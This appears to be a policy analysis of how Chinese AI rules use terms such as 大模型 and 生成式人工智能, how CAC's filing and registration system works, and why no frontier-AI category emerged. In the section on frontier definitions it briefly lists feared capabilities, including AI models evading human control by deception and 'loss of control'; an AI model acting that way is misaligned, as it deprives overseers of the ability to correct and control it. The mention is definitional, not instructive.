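# Large models and frontier AI in Chinese policy: the terms, the rules built on them, and what a capability-based category would change

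## The Chinese terms and what a regulatory category does

China's rules on artificial intelligence apply to generative AI services, large models and foundation models. The UK, the EU and California instead single out the most capable systems, which they call frontier AI or something similar, because these systems may pose severe risks. A Chinese equivalent, 前沿人工智能, seldom appears in Chinese rules. The term a rule uses determines which systems a regulator may inspect.

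A company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot, even a small one that runs on a phone, normally has to submit the service and a safety assessment to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, in a procedure called filing (备案). Providers had completed 1,245 filings by 31 October 2026, according to CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The 133 services added in September and October included three that run directly on phones. Another 955 applications had gone through registration (登记), a lighter procedure for products that call a model someone else has already filed.

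If a developer has a far stronger model but lets only its own engineers use it, the main Chinese rule does not apply. That rule, CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), known in English as the Interim Measures, exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the domestic public. In *平衡与发展*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) explain that CAC adopted public comments on its April 2023 draft and expressly excluded research and internal use. They think this greatly reduced the burden on model developers and reassured companies that wanted such tools for office work. The developer must still obey China's data and security laws, but it may not have to file anything.

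### Four terms and what they pick out

| Term | Literal meaning | English equivalent | What it selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 大模型 | big model | large model | size |
| 生成式人工智能 | generative-type artificial intelligence | generative AI | type of output |
| 基础模型, also 基座模型 | base model, pedestal model | foundation model | place in the supply chain |
| 前沿人工智能 | leading-edge artificial intelligence | frontier AI | rank in capability |

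大模型 ("large model") is the everyday term. *人工智能通用大模型市场竞争治理架构探设* (Chen and Dong, 2025), an article on competition law, defines it by the number of parameters, the values inside a model that training adjusts, and gives a range from several billion to several trillion. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that there is no agreed size at which a language model counts as "large". The Chinese term is also wider than "large language model", which has its own name, 大语言模型. A national standard for testing large models, *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration, includes a class of image models whose tasks are classifying pictures, dividing them into regions, detecting objects and recognising behaviour, none of which involves generating anything. A very big network that only spots defects in factory photographs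 can therefore be a 大模型, and the term doesn't indicate whether such a network is good or dangerous.

Article 22 of the Interim Measures defines generative AI as models and related technology that can generate text, images, audio, video or similar content. The definition does not depend on a model's size or skill. It covers a tiny model that writes couplets but not the factory inspection model.

The term "foundation model" comes from Stanford University. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) quotes the Stanford definition: a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of further tasks. In CSET's example, the foundation model is GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained further on chat data and then built into a product, ChatGPT. The Interim Measures never define the Chinese term, 基础模型. They use it once, in Article 7, which requires providers to use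 data and foundation models from lawful sources.

In practice Chinese writers blur the distinction between 大模型 and 基础模型. Chen and Dong divide large models into general, industry and vertical ones, then describe the general kind (通用大模型) as a 基座模型 that suits many fields. A 2025 compliance guideline from the Internet Society of China, an industry association, also mixes the terms. Its title, *人工智能通用大模型合规管理体系 指南*, uses 通用大模型 where the official English title has "general-purpose foundational model". Readers working from English versions therefore need to check which Chinese term the original uses.

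Unlike the other terms, 前沿人工智能 (frontier AI) classifies models by comparison. In ordinary Chinese, 前沿 describes the leading edge of any field, and journalists apply it to many technologies without implying danger. The narrower sense, in which the leading edge is also where the severe risks are, took shape in two conflicting English-language texts from 2023.

The first appeared in July. Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, defined frontier AI as very capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to ...". Their examples were helping a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control by deception. They chose the word "could" deliberately,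 because many of the precautions they propose come before anyone has established what a model can do. The definition therefore has to include models that might turn out to be dangerous.

The British government chose a different test for the AI Safety Summit it hosted that November. Its discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, defines frontier AI as very capable general-purpose models that are useful for many different tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A companion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, calls this the government's chosen definition and adds that, as of October 2023, it mainly covered foundation models consisting of very large neural networks.

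The British definition is relative. Some model is always the most advanced, so the category always has members, even if none of them is dangerous, and models leave it as newer ones surpass them. A category defined by dangerous capabilities can be empty. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought it probably was, because the models then on the market did not yet appear to have such capabilities. The category can also include many models, if cheap or old ones turn out to have these capabilities. A model does not leave this category through age alone, though Anderljung and colleagues allow that it might leave if society develops better defences.

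The definitions of the frontier by rank and by danger can be reconciled. Nobody could predict which model would first become dangerous, so Anderljung and colleagues advised regulators to assume that the next state-of-the-art models might, which makes rank a proxy for danger. Some coauthors would have gone further and defined the frontier by novelty and breadth of capability alone.

Three models show how the four sets overlap. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is one of Stanford's own examples of a foundation model. But it has only a few hundred million parameters, well short of the billions Chen and Dong specify, and developers mostly used it to classify and search text, not to write it. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 is generative, and a company offering something like it to the Chinese public would come under the Interim Measures, but the UK government did not count it as frontier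 AI because its capabilities were too narrow. The model behind ChatGPT in late 2023 belonged to all four sets. It is still large, generative and a base for other products, but by the British test it has long stopped being frontier AI.

### What brings a system under a rule

A legal category applies through a trigger, the fact that brings a system under the rule. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of terms from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains that choosing a trigger is risky because a statutory definition fixes both the scope of a law and the authority of the agency that enforces it. If lawmakers pick a term as a proxy for what worries them and the technology then changes, the term no longer matches the worry. The survey calls this "governance misspecification", and one of its examples is the American export controls on high-performance computers in the 1990s. Officials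 set a fixed threshold of computing speed, but ordinary computers kept getting faster. The government had to revise the threshold six times within a decade, while the controls became less and less effective.

For AI models the candidates fall into three broad kinds: offer to the public, training compute and measured capability.

In the puzzle above, the Chinese trigger is service to the public. A company knows before launch whether it is about to offer something to the public, and a regulator can find the product in an app store. The trigger also fits the harm that the Interim Measures mostly address, which is unlawful or false content reaching a large audience. But it is a very limited guide to what a model can do, so the rules cover a weak public chatbot and miss a strong model used only inside the company. Whether that gap matters depends on whether one thinks a model can do serious damage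 before anyone outside the developer has used it. Anderljung and colleagues think it can, or at least that regulators should not wait to find out, and they want oversight during development as well as after release.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A threshold based on it is simple and objective, and a developer can tell from its plans, before training starts, whether the model will pass it. Since compute is expensive, the threshold also tends to fall on companies that can afford to comply. Several foreign laws use such thresholds. Anderljung and colleagues also list weaknesses. Better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, so over time increasingly dangerous models will fall below a fixed threshold. One remedy they suggest is a threshold that falls by formula as algorithms improve. The threshold also leaves a loophole, because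 a developer can release a model just below it, and somebody else can download that model and train it further.

Measured capability is the criterion closest to the actual worry. A duty might begin, for instance, when a model can break into a well-defended network without help. But nobody knows whether the rule applies to a model until someone has tested it, and by then the model exists. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues saw no rigorous way to tell from a training plan whether a model would be dangerous. They considered letting an expert regulator keep a list of dangerous capabilities and revise it as the technology changed, but worried that the list might be too rigid for the pace of progress, or might grow each year until it overburdened developers. They conceded that their own definition was too imprecise to use in regulation.

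A capability trigger can be set relative to other models as well as at an absolute level. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, published a risk policy on 3 December 2026 that uses relative triggers. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that the company sorts each unreleased model into one of three tiers in each area of risk. A model in L1 is weaker in that area than the strongest open-weight model available. A model in L2 equals or beats that model, and one in L3 equals or beats the frontier models that other companies offer only through controlled channels. From L2 upwards, an internal ethics committee must approve any release of the weights. A model's tier therefore depends partly on DeepSeek's competitors. If a rival releases a stronger open-weight model, an unreleased DeepSeek model can drop from L2 to L1 with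 no change in what it can do.

A lawmaker can combine triggers. Compute can serve as an easy-to-apply first filter, with capability tests for models above the compute threshold. Anderljung and colleagues lean towards a similar approach.

### Who writes the Chinese texts, and how far they bind

CAC is both a Communist Party body, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and a state body, the Cyberspace Administration, and its website gives both names. It led the drafting of the Interim Measures, which its director signed alongside the heads of six other departments, including the minister of industry and information technology. That ministry, MIIT, is responsible for AI as an industry. With the Party cyberspace office, it issued the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), a plan for drawing up China's AI standards.

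Technical committees draft the standards, and their terms differ by institution. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote the safety requirements behind CAC's filing system, which use the term "generative AI services". The testing standard for large models (大模型) came from TC28, the information technology committee, and lists an MIIT institute as its first drafter. To a fair extent, then, the people who police content use "generative AI", while those who promote and measure the industry use 大模型.

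The texts these bodies produce differ in legal force. The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes laws, which rank highest. Regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, come next, followed by departmental rules such as the Interim Measures. Article 21 of the Interim Measures reflects this ranking by having officials penalize providers under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and other higher legislation. Where that legislation contains no applicable penalty, the departments may only issue a warning or public criticism and order a correction, and if the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service.

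National standards rank lower. Most of those that matter here carry the prefix GB/T, where the T means that a standard is recommended, not compulsory. They can still have practical force when a regulator uses them to assess companies. A lower-ranking document can also become a national standard. In February 2024 the cybersecurity committee, TC260, published *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), the basic safety requirements for generative AI services, as its own technical document. A text with the same name became a national standard in April 2025, State Administration for Market Regulation and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and took effect that November. CSET, which translated it, doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. Standards from associations, such as the Internet Society of China's guideline,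 carry even less weight.

Guidance frameworks, including TC260's AI Safety Governance Frameworks, set out risks and recommend responses. They carry no penalties and are mainly useful as a sign of what officials may require later.

Company pledges have the least force. DeepSeek's policy is one such pledge, and it is where the frontier term appears in full. According to National Business Daily's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), the company warns that 前沿通用人工智能模型 (frontier general-purpose AI models) may already show the potential to cause systemic harm, and it names cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek describes the document as an internal framework, which leaves enforcement to the company's own committee. Liu doubts that developers will keep such promises once safety conflicts with commercial interest.

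## Why Chinese policy came to speak of large models, 2020 to 2023

大模型 began as an abbreviation of 大规模预训练模型, "large-scale pre-trained model". Chinese researchers kept the first character and the last two. They needed a short name because many groups suddenly wanted to build such models. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor. GPT-3 could often handle a new task after seeing a few examples, without further training. *A Roadmap for Big Model* (Yuan, Zhao et al., 2022) describes the change as a move from "different models for different tasks" to one large pre-trained model for many. The survey has a hundred authors, from universities and from companies such as Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance, and it uses the same abbreviation in English, "big models".

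The survey came from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute that already had its own large models, called WuDao (悟道). BAAI released WuDao 1.0 in March 2021. The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily later called it 中国首个人工智能大模型 ("China's first large AI model") in *同一模型完成多场景任务* (2021). WuDao 2.0 followed on 1 June with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3 and slightly more than the 1.6 trillion of Google's Switch Transformer. *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布* (Hua, 2021) reported that it was the largest model in the world.

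WuDao 2.0 used a mixture-of-experts design, which divides a network into many parts and runs only a few of them on any given input. Its parameter total is therefore not comparable with that of GPT-3, which uses all its parameters every time. The server maker Inspur seems to have counted the two kinds of model separately. Its Yuan 1.0, released in September 2021, had 245.7 billion parameters, about a seventh of WuDao's total, yet Inspur's *“源1.0”大模型技术白皮书* (2022) calls it the largest Chinese-language 单体 ("single-body") model. The vocabulary had not quite settled by August 2022, since the white paper has 大模型 in its title but often uses 巨量模型 ("huge-quantity model") in the text. Both terms refer to size, which developers were competing on.

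BAAI's leaders presented large models as infrastructure. At the WuDao 2.0 launch, its chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, called 大模型+大算力 ("large models plus large computing power") a workable path to artificial general intelligence. He compared a large model to a power station that burns data and supplies intelligence to every application connected to it, and called such models 战略基础设施 ("strategic infrastructure"). BAAI's president, Huang Tiejun, made an economic argument to Science and Technology Daily that autumn, saying that small firms could use a shared model without hiring many AI specialists. The newspaper summed up the shift with a pun, from 大炼模型 to 炼大模型, roughly from "mass smelting of models" to "smelting large models". The first phrase echoes 大炼钢铁, the backyard steel drive of the Great Leap Forward.

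The same article shows how Stanford's term entered Chinese. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a paper by Stanford researchers, had introduced "foundation model" earlier in 2021. The newspaper translated the term as 基础模型 and said such models were "also called large models by researchers in China" (也被国内研究者称为大模型). Yuan and colleagues equated the two terms in English five months later. Chinese usage has therefore treated them as interchangeable since at least 2021.

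The article gives the Stanford paper's title in two versions, first with 挑战 ("challenges") and later with 风险 ("risks"). The slip probably means little, because the article includes the paper's main warning, that every model built on a foundation model inherits its defects. The survey repeats that warning. It has a chapter on governance and another on reliability and security, which covers adversarial attacks and poisoned training data. So Chinese researchers were discussing the risks of large models before ChatGPT, but they discussed large models in general and did not set the most capable ones apart.

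### Cities adopt the word

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, SenseTime and many smaller Chinese firms rushed to release their own chatbots and the models behind them. Before April 2023, 85% of new entries in CAC's algorithm registry were recommendation, search or filtering algorithms, according to Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. In the following months the number of generative algorithms grew more than tenfold, and 16 of them were large language models from Chinese providers. *China’s AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 registry records, also finds an influx of developers in mid-2023 and suggests the state may have coordinated it.

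City governments wanted a share of this, and they adopted the researchers' term, "large model". On 13 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT appeared, Beijing's economy and information technology bureau published a white paper on the city's AI industry. China Daily's *北京:支持头部企业打造对标ChatGPT的大模型* (2023) reports its main promise, to support leading companies in building 对标ChatGPT的大模型 ("large models to benchmark against ChatGPT"). The city had 1,048 core AI companies at the time, 29% of the national total.

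Beijing's plan for 2023 to 2025, dated 30 May in the city's official English version (2023), turned the promise into specific tasks. The Beijing municipal government's drafting note lists 16 of them, including building a 大模型技术产业生态 ("technical and industrial ecosystem for large models"). It also sets a target of 300 billion yuan for the city's core AI industry by 2025.

Shanghai went further and put the term in a policy title. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023‑2025年）* (2023), issued on 20 October, promises special rewards for major results and help for companies building internationally competitive large models. It defines the term as 大规模预训练模型（以下简称"大模型"）, "large-scale pre-trained models (hereafter 'large models')". The definition uses the researchers' abbreviation and gives no parameter count.

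One of the five bodies that jointly issued the Shanghai measures was the Party's municipal cyberspace office, the local arm of the system that polices online content. The cyberspace bureaucracy was clearly willing to use 大模型 when promoting industry. But when CAC and other national departments wrote binding duties that summer, they regulated 生成式人工智能 (generative AI) services.

### Why no frontier category appeared beside it

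None of these documents singles out the most capable models as a class for regulation. Five explanations seem possible. The English term may have arrived too late, or the regulator's remit may have led it to focus on other things. The word 前沿 may have had the wrong connotation. Chinese developers may have had little reason to define rules by a frontier they had not reached, or officials may have distrusted a category coined in America and Britain. The dated texts support some of these explanations much better than others.

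Timing explains why the first generative AI rule had no frontier AI category, but it explains little about later rules. CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023. The Chinese text, reproduced in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023), does not contain 大模型, 基础模型 or 前沿. Anderljung and colleagues published their definition of frontier AI in July, and the British government published its own in the autumn. The order issuing the final rule, the Interim Measures, is dated 10 July but records that a CAC meeting approved them on 23 May. English speakers may have used "frontier AI" loosely before the summer, but CAC's drafters had no settled category to borrow.

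On 27 December 2025 CAC published *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）* (2025), a draft on AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. Article 2 applies it to products and services offered to the public in mainland China, the same trigger as in 2023. The British definition was two years old by then, so something other than timing must have kept the trigger in place.

The regulator's remit is a more likely explanation, and it is well documented. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows CAC's AI rules back to the Party's attacks on Toutiao, a news app that used an algorithm to choose stories. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee named recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in an outline of legal work for the next five years. CAC then issued a regulation on each.

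The first was CAC's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), the provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force from 1 March 2022. They cover services that use any of five kinds of algorithm to supply information to users. The first kind listed is 生成合成类, algorithms that generate or synthesise content. A provider must file if its service has 舆论属性或者社会动员能力 ("public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation"). Within ten working days of launch, it must submit its name, the service's form and field, the algorithm type, a self-assessment and the information it proposes to make public. If the papers are complete, the regulator has thirty working days to accept the filing and issue a number.

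Article 23 of the same provisions requires regulators to grade providers, so China had a tiered scheme for algorithms before ChatGPT existed. The criteria are public opinion attributes or mobilising capacity, type of content, number of users, importance of the data and degree of interference with users' behaviour. They mostly measure reach and influence. By these criteria, a popular news feed would rank far above an unreleased model with expert hacking skills, because the model has no users to influence. As Sheehan points out, the term 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) doesn't appear in the provisions.

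The rule on deepfakes became CAC's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), the provisions on "deep synthesis". Three departments issued them on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's launch. Article 23 defines deep synthesis as the use of deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to make text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, and its first group of examples includes 问答对话 ("question-and-answer dialogue"). The provisions would therefore have covered a Chinese company offering a chatbot to the public from January 2023, when they took effect. Article 19 keeps the filing duty from the algorithm provisions and extends it to 技术支持者 ("technical supporters"), the firms that supply the technology behind someone else's service.

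Article 15, however, requires a safety assessment from anyone who provides models or other tools with functions for generating or editing either faces, voices and other biometric information or special objects and scenes that may affect national security or the national image. This duty depends on what a tool can do, not on how many people use it. CAC was therefore able to write a trigger based on function when it saw a reason to. The functions it chose concern false and sensitive content, as one would expect from an internet regulator.

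CAC nevertheless judged the deep-synthesis provisions inadequate for ChatGPT, because it had written them with deepfakes in mind. Its April 2023 draft reused most of the existing regulatory mechanisms. Article 6 requires providers to follow the filing procedure in the algorithm provisions, and Article 16 requires them to label content under the deep-synthesis provisions. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes the draft as covering "almost the exact same ground" as the deep-synthesis rule, with more attention to text and training data. A different bureau inside CAC appears to have written the draft, so the resemblance probably reflects the agency's habits more than those of one group of drafters.

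Article 19 of the draft mentions one skill that foreign writers on frontier AI worry about, writing malicious software. It lists this alongside spam and online hype as something users might do with a product. If they do, the provider must suspend or end the service, but the model's ability to write such software does not itself trigger any duty.

These texts document the inheritance very well, but they do not prove that anyone at CAC considered a capability category and left it to another agency. CAC's remit also may not fully explain the outcome, because CAC did not act alone. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, note that more departments joined between the draft and the final version of the algorithm rule, including MIIT, the industry ministry. The market regulator also joined, and Sheehan thinks it was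 probably responsible for a new clause against monopolistic use of algorithms. Any of the departments that joined CAC in issuing the Interim Measures, such as the ministries of science and public security, could likewise have pressed for a clause on dangerous capabilities, but the final text has none. Most likely, CAC's remit set the template, and no other department cared enough about severe risks in mid-2023 to insist on adding to it.

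In planning texts, 前沿 ("frontier") generally marks research that the state wants more of, as in the stock phrase 前沿技术 ("frontier technology"). The Shanghai measures list basic theory of general AI, AI for science, robotics-style embodied AI and city-scale large models as 前沿研究 ("frontier research") to support. The Beijing municipal government's draft of its 2023–2025 plan calls for more 前沿应用技术研究 ("research on frontier applied technology"), and the drafting note lists 前沿基础理论创新 ("innovation in frontier basic theory") among the same tasks as the large-model ecosystem. An official used to this language might well find it odd to attach filing requirements and restrictions to 前沿.

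But nobody in these texts rejects the term because it sounds flattering. "Frontier" is flattering in English too, and Anderljung and colleagues still used it for models that could be dangerous. DeepSeek has since done the same in Chinese with 前沿通用人工智能模型. The connotation may have made the frontier label less likely to occur to a Chinese drafter in 2023, but it can't have been much of a barrier.

An earlier change of wording suggests that companies had some influence over such choices. The Central Committee's outline of December 2020 used the term 深度伪造 (deepfakes, literally "deep forgery"). By January 2022 the draft rule used 深度合成, "deep synthesis". Sheehan credits the change to Tencent, which popularised the milder term while the policy was taking shape. Developers who disliked "forgery" would presumably also have disliked a category that singled out their best models as dangerous. There is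 no record of such lobbying in 2023, though, perhaps because nobody had proposed the category.

Distrust of an Anglo-American label is the explanation with the least evidence. No Chinese text discussed here gives it as a reason, and the habits of Chinese regulators count against it. Sheehan describes academics, companies and officials who adapted foreign ideas whether they came "from a geopolitical friend or foe", including ideas from New York City's debates on algorithmic transparency. "Foundation model" is an American term, and CAC put its Chinese translation into the Interim Measures within two years of its coining. A regulator might still accept an engineering term from Stanford but resist a security category promoted by the British government, though for 2023 that is a guess about motives.

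China's relative position is harder to judge, but in 2023 many people in China thought the country was behind. The Beijing draft admits to weak original innovation and to 部分关键核心技术受制于人 ("some key core technologies under others' control"). The city also asked its companies to benchmark against ChatGPT, which plainly implies that ChatGPT was ahead. *GLM*, a set of slides from 2024 or later by Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who helped lead WuDao, says more bluntly that ChatGPT and GPT-4 revealed a 代差 ("generation gap") in large-model research. *大型语言模型行业图谱* (Zhu and Liu, 2024), from a finance research centre at Tsinghua, is more positive and says that China followed quickly in 2023 and took a leading position with its own platforms. Tang's judgement deserves more weight because he builds the models.

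The rest of this argument is inference. If the most dangerous models were American, a Chinese rule aimed at the leading edge would have had few or no domestic models to regulate, at least if it defined that edge by world rank, while a rule on public services had hundreds of applicants. That was a clear incentive to regulate services instead, but no official or developer gives it as a reason in the texts of 2023. The history of the word 大模型 also fits this explanation badly. BAAI promoted the word in 2021 while announcing the largest model in the world, so its leaders were not choosing a modest term because their position was weak.

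Chinese developers have since largely caught up, but the term 大模型 ("large model") is still in use. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, set off a new wave of filings. Qian's records, which run to November 2025, include the 中国-东盟法律大模型, a legal model for China and Southeast Asia from an information centre in Guangxi. The national standard for testing models, published in 2025, also has 大模型 in its title. If Chinese writers had said "large model" because they could not say "frontier model", the leading developers, at least, would probably have switched as the gap closed.

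The word's breadth probably explains its survival better. A regional legal assistant is not a frontier model, but it can be a large model, and local governments want many such products. Qian found that dozens of cities pay between 500,000 and 5 million yuan for each model filed, and that many local governments cite the number of models as a sign of competitiveness. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its top reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. A frontier category would include few models by design, so it would be of little use to a district that wants to report many.

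The continued use of 大模型 is therefore strong evidence against position as the reason people use that word, but weaker evidence against position as the reason nobody added a second category for the strongest models. Words and procedures often outlast the conditions that produced them.

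## The 2023 Interim Measures and the filing system

CAC softened its generative AI rule considerably between the April 2023 draft and the text it issued that July. The final Interim Measures have 24 articles, up from 21 in the draft, and much of the new material encourages the industry. Cai Peng of the law firm Zhong Lun compared the two versions in *新法速递* (2023) and thought the duties in the final text were more restrained.

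The official explanation of the Measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问* (2023), lists four problems that generative AI had already caused: false information, violations of personal information rights, poor data security, and bias. A weak model can cause all four. The same text cites Xi Jinping's instruction to the Politburo to value the development of 通用人工智能 ("general AI") and guard against risks. The Measures regulate generative services, although the Party leadership was already discussing general AI.

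### What the articles require

*《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a marked-up comparison by the law firm Han Kun, shows that Article 2 of the draft covered anyone who 研发、利用 ("develops or uses") generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China. That wording could be read to include the development work behind a public product. The final article covers only the use of the technology to provide content to the domestic public, and it adds the exemption for research and internal use.

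The word "domestic" means that the Measures cover foreign companies that serve users in mainland China but not Chinese companies that serve only foreigners. Article 20, which was not in the draft, has CAC notify "relevant institutions" to take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules, which presumably means blocking them.

Article 3 provides for 分类分级监管, supervision by category and grade, which was also new in the final text. Article 16 directs the responsible departments to write the graded rules and fit them to the technology's features and its uses in particular industries. Neither article gives criteria. Grades could depend on the number of users, the industry or the model's abilities, so the Measures would allow a capability tier but don't require one.

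The draft of Article 7, which covers training, made providers responsible for the lawfulness of their training data and required them to guarantee that it was true, accurate, objective and diverse. The final text requires only that they take effective measures to improve those qualities. It also extends the requirement of a lawful source from data to foundation models, but doesn't explain what makes a model's source lawful.

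The duty to file is in Article 17. The draft required every provider to apply to CAC for a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering a generative AI product to the public. The final version limits both duties to services with public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation, a phrase from CAC's older algorithm rules, and drops the word "before". For the filing procedure, it refers to those rules, which let a company file up to ten working days after launch.

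Article 19 gives officials their most detailed view of a model. During an inspection, a provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules, and how its algorithm works, and must give technical help. The list does not include the computing power used in training or the results of any tests for dangerous capabilities, though an inspector might be able to obtain these under the general duty to help.

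Article 22 defines generative AI by its 内容生成能力, the ability to generate content. The definition uses the word "capability" (能力), but in a sense that covers any text generator. The draft listed computer code among the outputs, and the final version omits it, probably with no legal effect, because the list ends with "and other content". The same article counts a company as a provider even if it offers its model only through an API, an interface that lets other software call the model.

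Several smaller changes also made the rule easier to live with:

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Users' identity | Providers must require real identity information | Providers sign a service agreement with registered users |
| Illegal output | Retrain or otherwise prevent a repeat within three months | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline |
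| Fines set by the rule itself | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

### How a company files

The Measures contain very little detail on how filing works. The fullest account is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024.

A company typically begins with the ordinary algorithm filing (算法备案) that CAC introduced in 2022. The lawyers described it as fairly easy and largely a formality. Some products need nothing more. For a generative AI product open to the public, though, the company must go through a second and much harder procedure, for which it prepares five attachments:

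1. a report on its own safety assessment
2. the service agreement for users
3. its rules for labelling training data
4. a list of keywords to block
5. the set of questions it used to test the model

The company also creates test accounts for the provincial cyberspace office so that officials can question the model before launch. Some lawyers said that CAC had outsourced these tests to other agencies. What the testers ask has not been officially published, but everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected content security to come first. If CAC is not satisfied with the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds. One lawyer said that it isn't really possible to fail. But a company can be stuck in the process for a long time.

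When a service passes the filing process, the provincial office announces it and CAC adds it to a national list. CAC's November 2026 notice then requires the provider to display the model's name and filing number prominently in the product or on its details page. Providers appear to stay in contact with the regulator after launch, much as other online platforms do.

The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices ran their own tests or only forwarded papers to Beijing, and about whether the company or CAC starts the second procedure. Practice may differ between provinces, and it may have become more uniform since 2024, when fewer than 200 services had filed.

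Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many firms now merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence. But Sheehan thought regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The evidence on practice favours Sheehan, since officials test a model before launch and can keep it offline. A 2026 article by two lawyers, Zhu and Lü, *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?"), likewise treats filing as a step to complete before launch. CAC thus runs something close to an approval system, although the procedure the Measures refer to was designed for notification after the fact.

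### Filing, registration and the line between them

A company that builds its product on someone else's filed model can usually take the lighter route, registration (登记). In Zhu and Lü's comparison of the two, a provider making a filing has to explain where the model came from, what data trained it, what the service can do, and how it controls content and risk. In a registration, the underlying model has already been through that process, so officials mainly want to know who operates the new application, which model it calls, what it offers, and how the operator will keep it safe.

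| Procedure | What it covers | Who handles it | How demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing (算法备案) | Recommendation, deep-synthesis and similar algorithms with public influence | CAC's algorithm filing system | Largely a formality |
| Generative AI filing (生成式人工智能服务备案) | A generative AI service open to the public | Provincial cyberspace office, then CAC | Documents, test accounts and possibly several rounds of changes |
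| Registration (登记) | An application that directly calls a filed model | Local cyberspace office | Lighter, because it relies on the model's filing |

The older algorithm filing still exists alongside the newer procedures. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), by Xie, Ren and Zhou of Han Kun, lists it among the duties that come with deep-synthesis services. CAC also publishes the results separately. Han Kun's list of new rules for March 2026 includes a sixteenth batch of deep-synthesis algorithm filings on 12 March and a notice of generative AI filings on 17 March.

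It can be hard to tell whether a company needs a full filing or only registration. According to Zhu and Lü, a company normally only has to register if it writes prompts for a filed model, arranges it into a workflow, connects it to a document library or sets its output format. But it should consider a full filing if it trains or alters the model so substantially that it now controls a separate one, or if it installs an unfiled open-source model on its own servers and offers it to the public.

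No public rule sets how much fine-tuning is too much. Zhu and Lü would consider whether the model's weights have changed, whether its capabilities have changed in substance, whether the company controls the model independently, and who is responsible for the output. As these lawyers interpret the system, capability therefore has a small role in deciding which procedure a public product needs. A change in capability does not bring a private model into the system.

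### Why people call it "large model filing"

Practitioners needed a name for the second procedure because Article 17 mentions only algorithm filing. In summer 2023 some lawyers called it 安全评估 2.0 ("security assessment 2.0"), since officials were falling back on a 2018 assessment for new technologies and applications. According to Bit Wise, lawyers settled on 生成式人工智能（大语言模型）备案 ("generative AI (large language model) filing") after the final Measures came out. The name, usually shortened to 大模型备案 ("large model filing"), distinguishes this difficult procedure from the easy algorithm filing.

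Bit Wise's claim that China's regulators did not use the term was too strong even when it was published, because the same article quotes CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, promising in August 2024 to improve 大模型备案流程 ("the large model filing process"). By April 2026 CAC was also using the term in enforcement. Zhu and Lü quote a national campaign against failures to carry out 大模型备案登记义务 ("large model filing and registration duties"). CAC's periodic notices still use the legal wording, "generative AI services".

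Other official and state publications mix the two terms. The Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) reports a new batch of generative AI service filings, then gives the city's total as over 200 "registered large models", or 30% of the national total. The China Daily headline *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* combines both terms.

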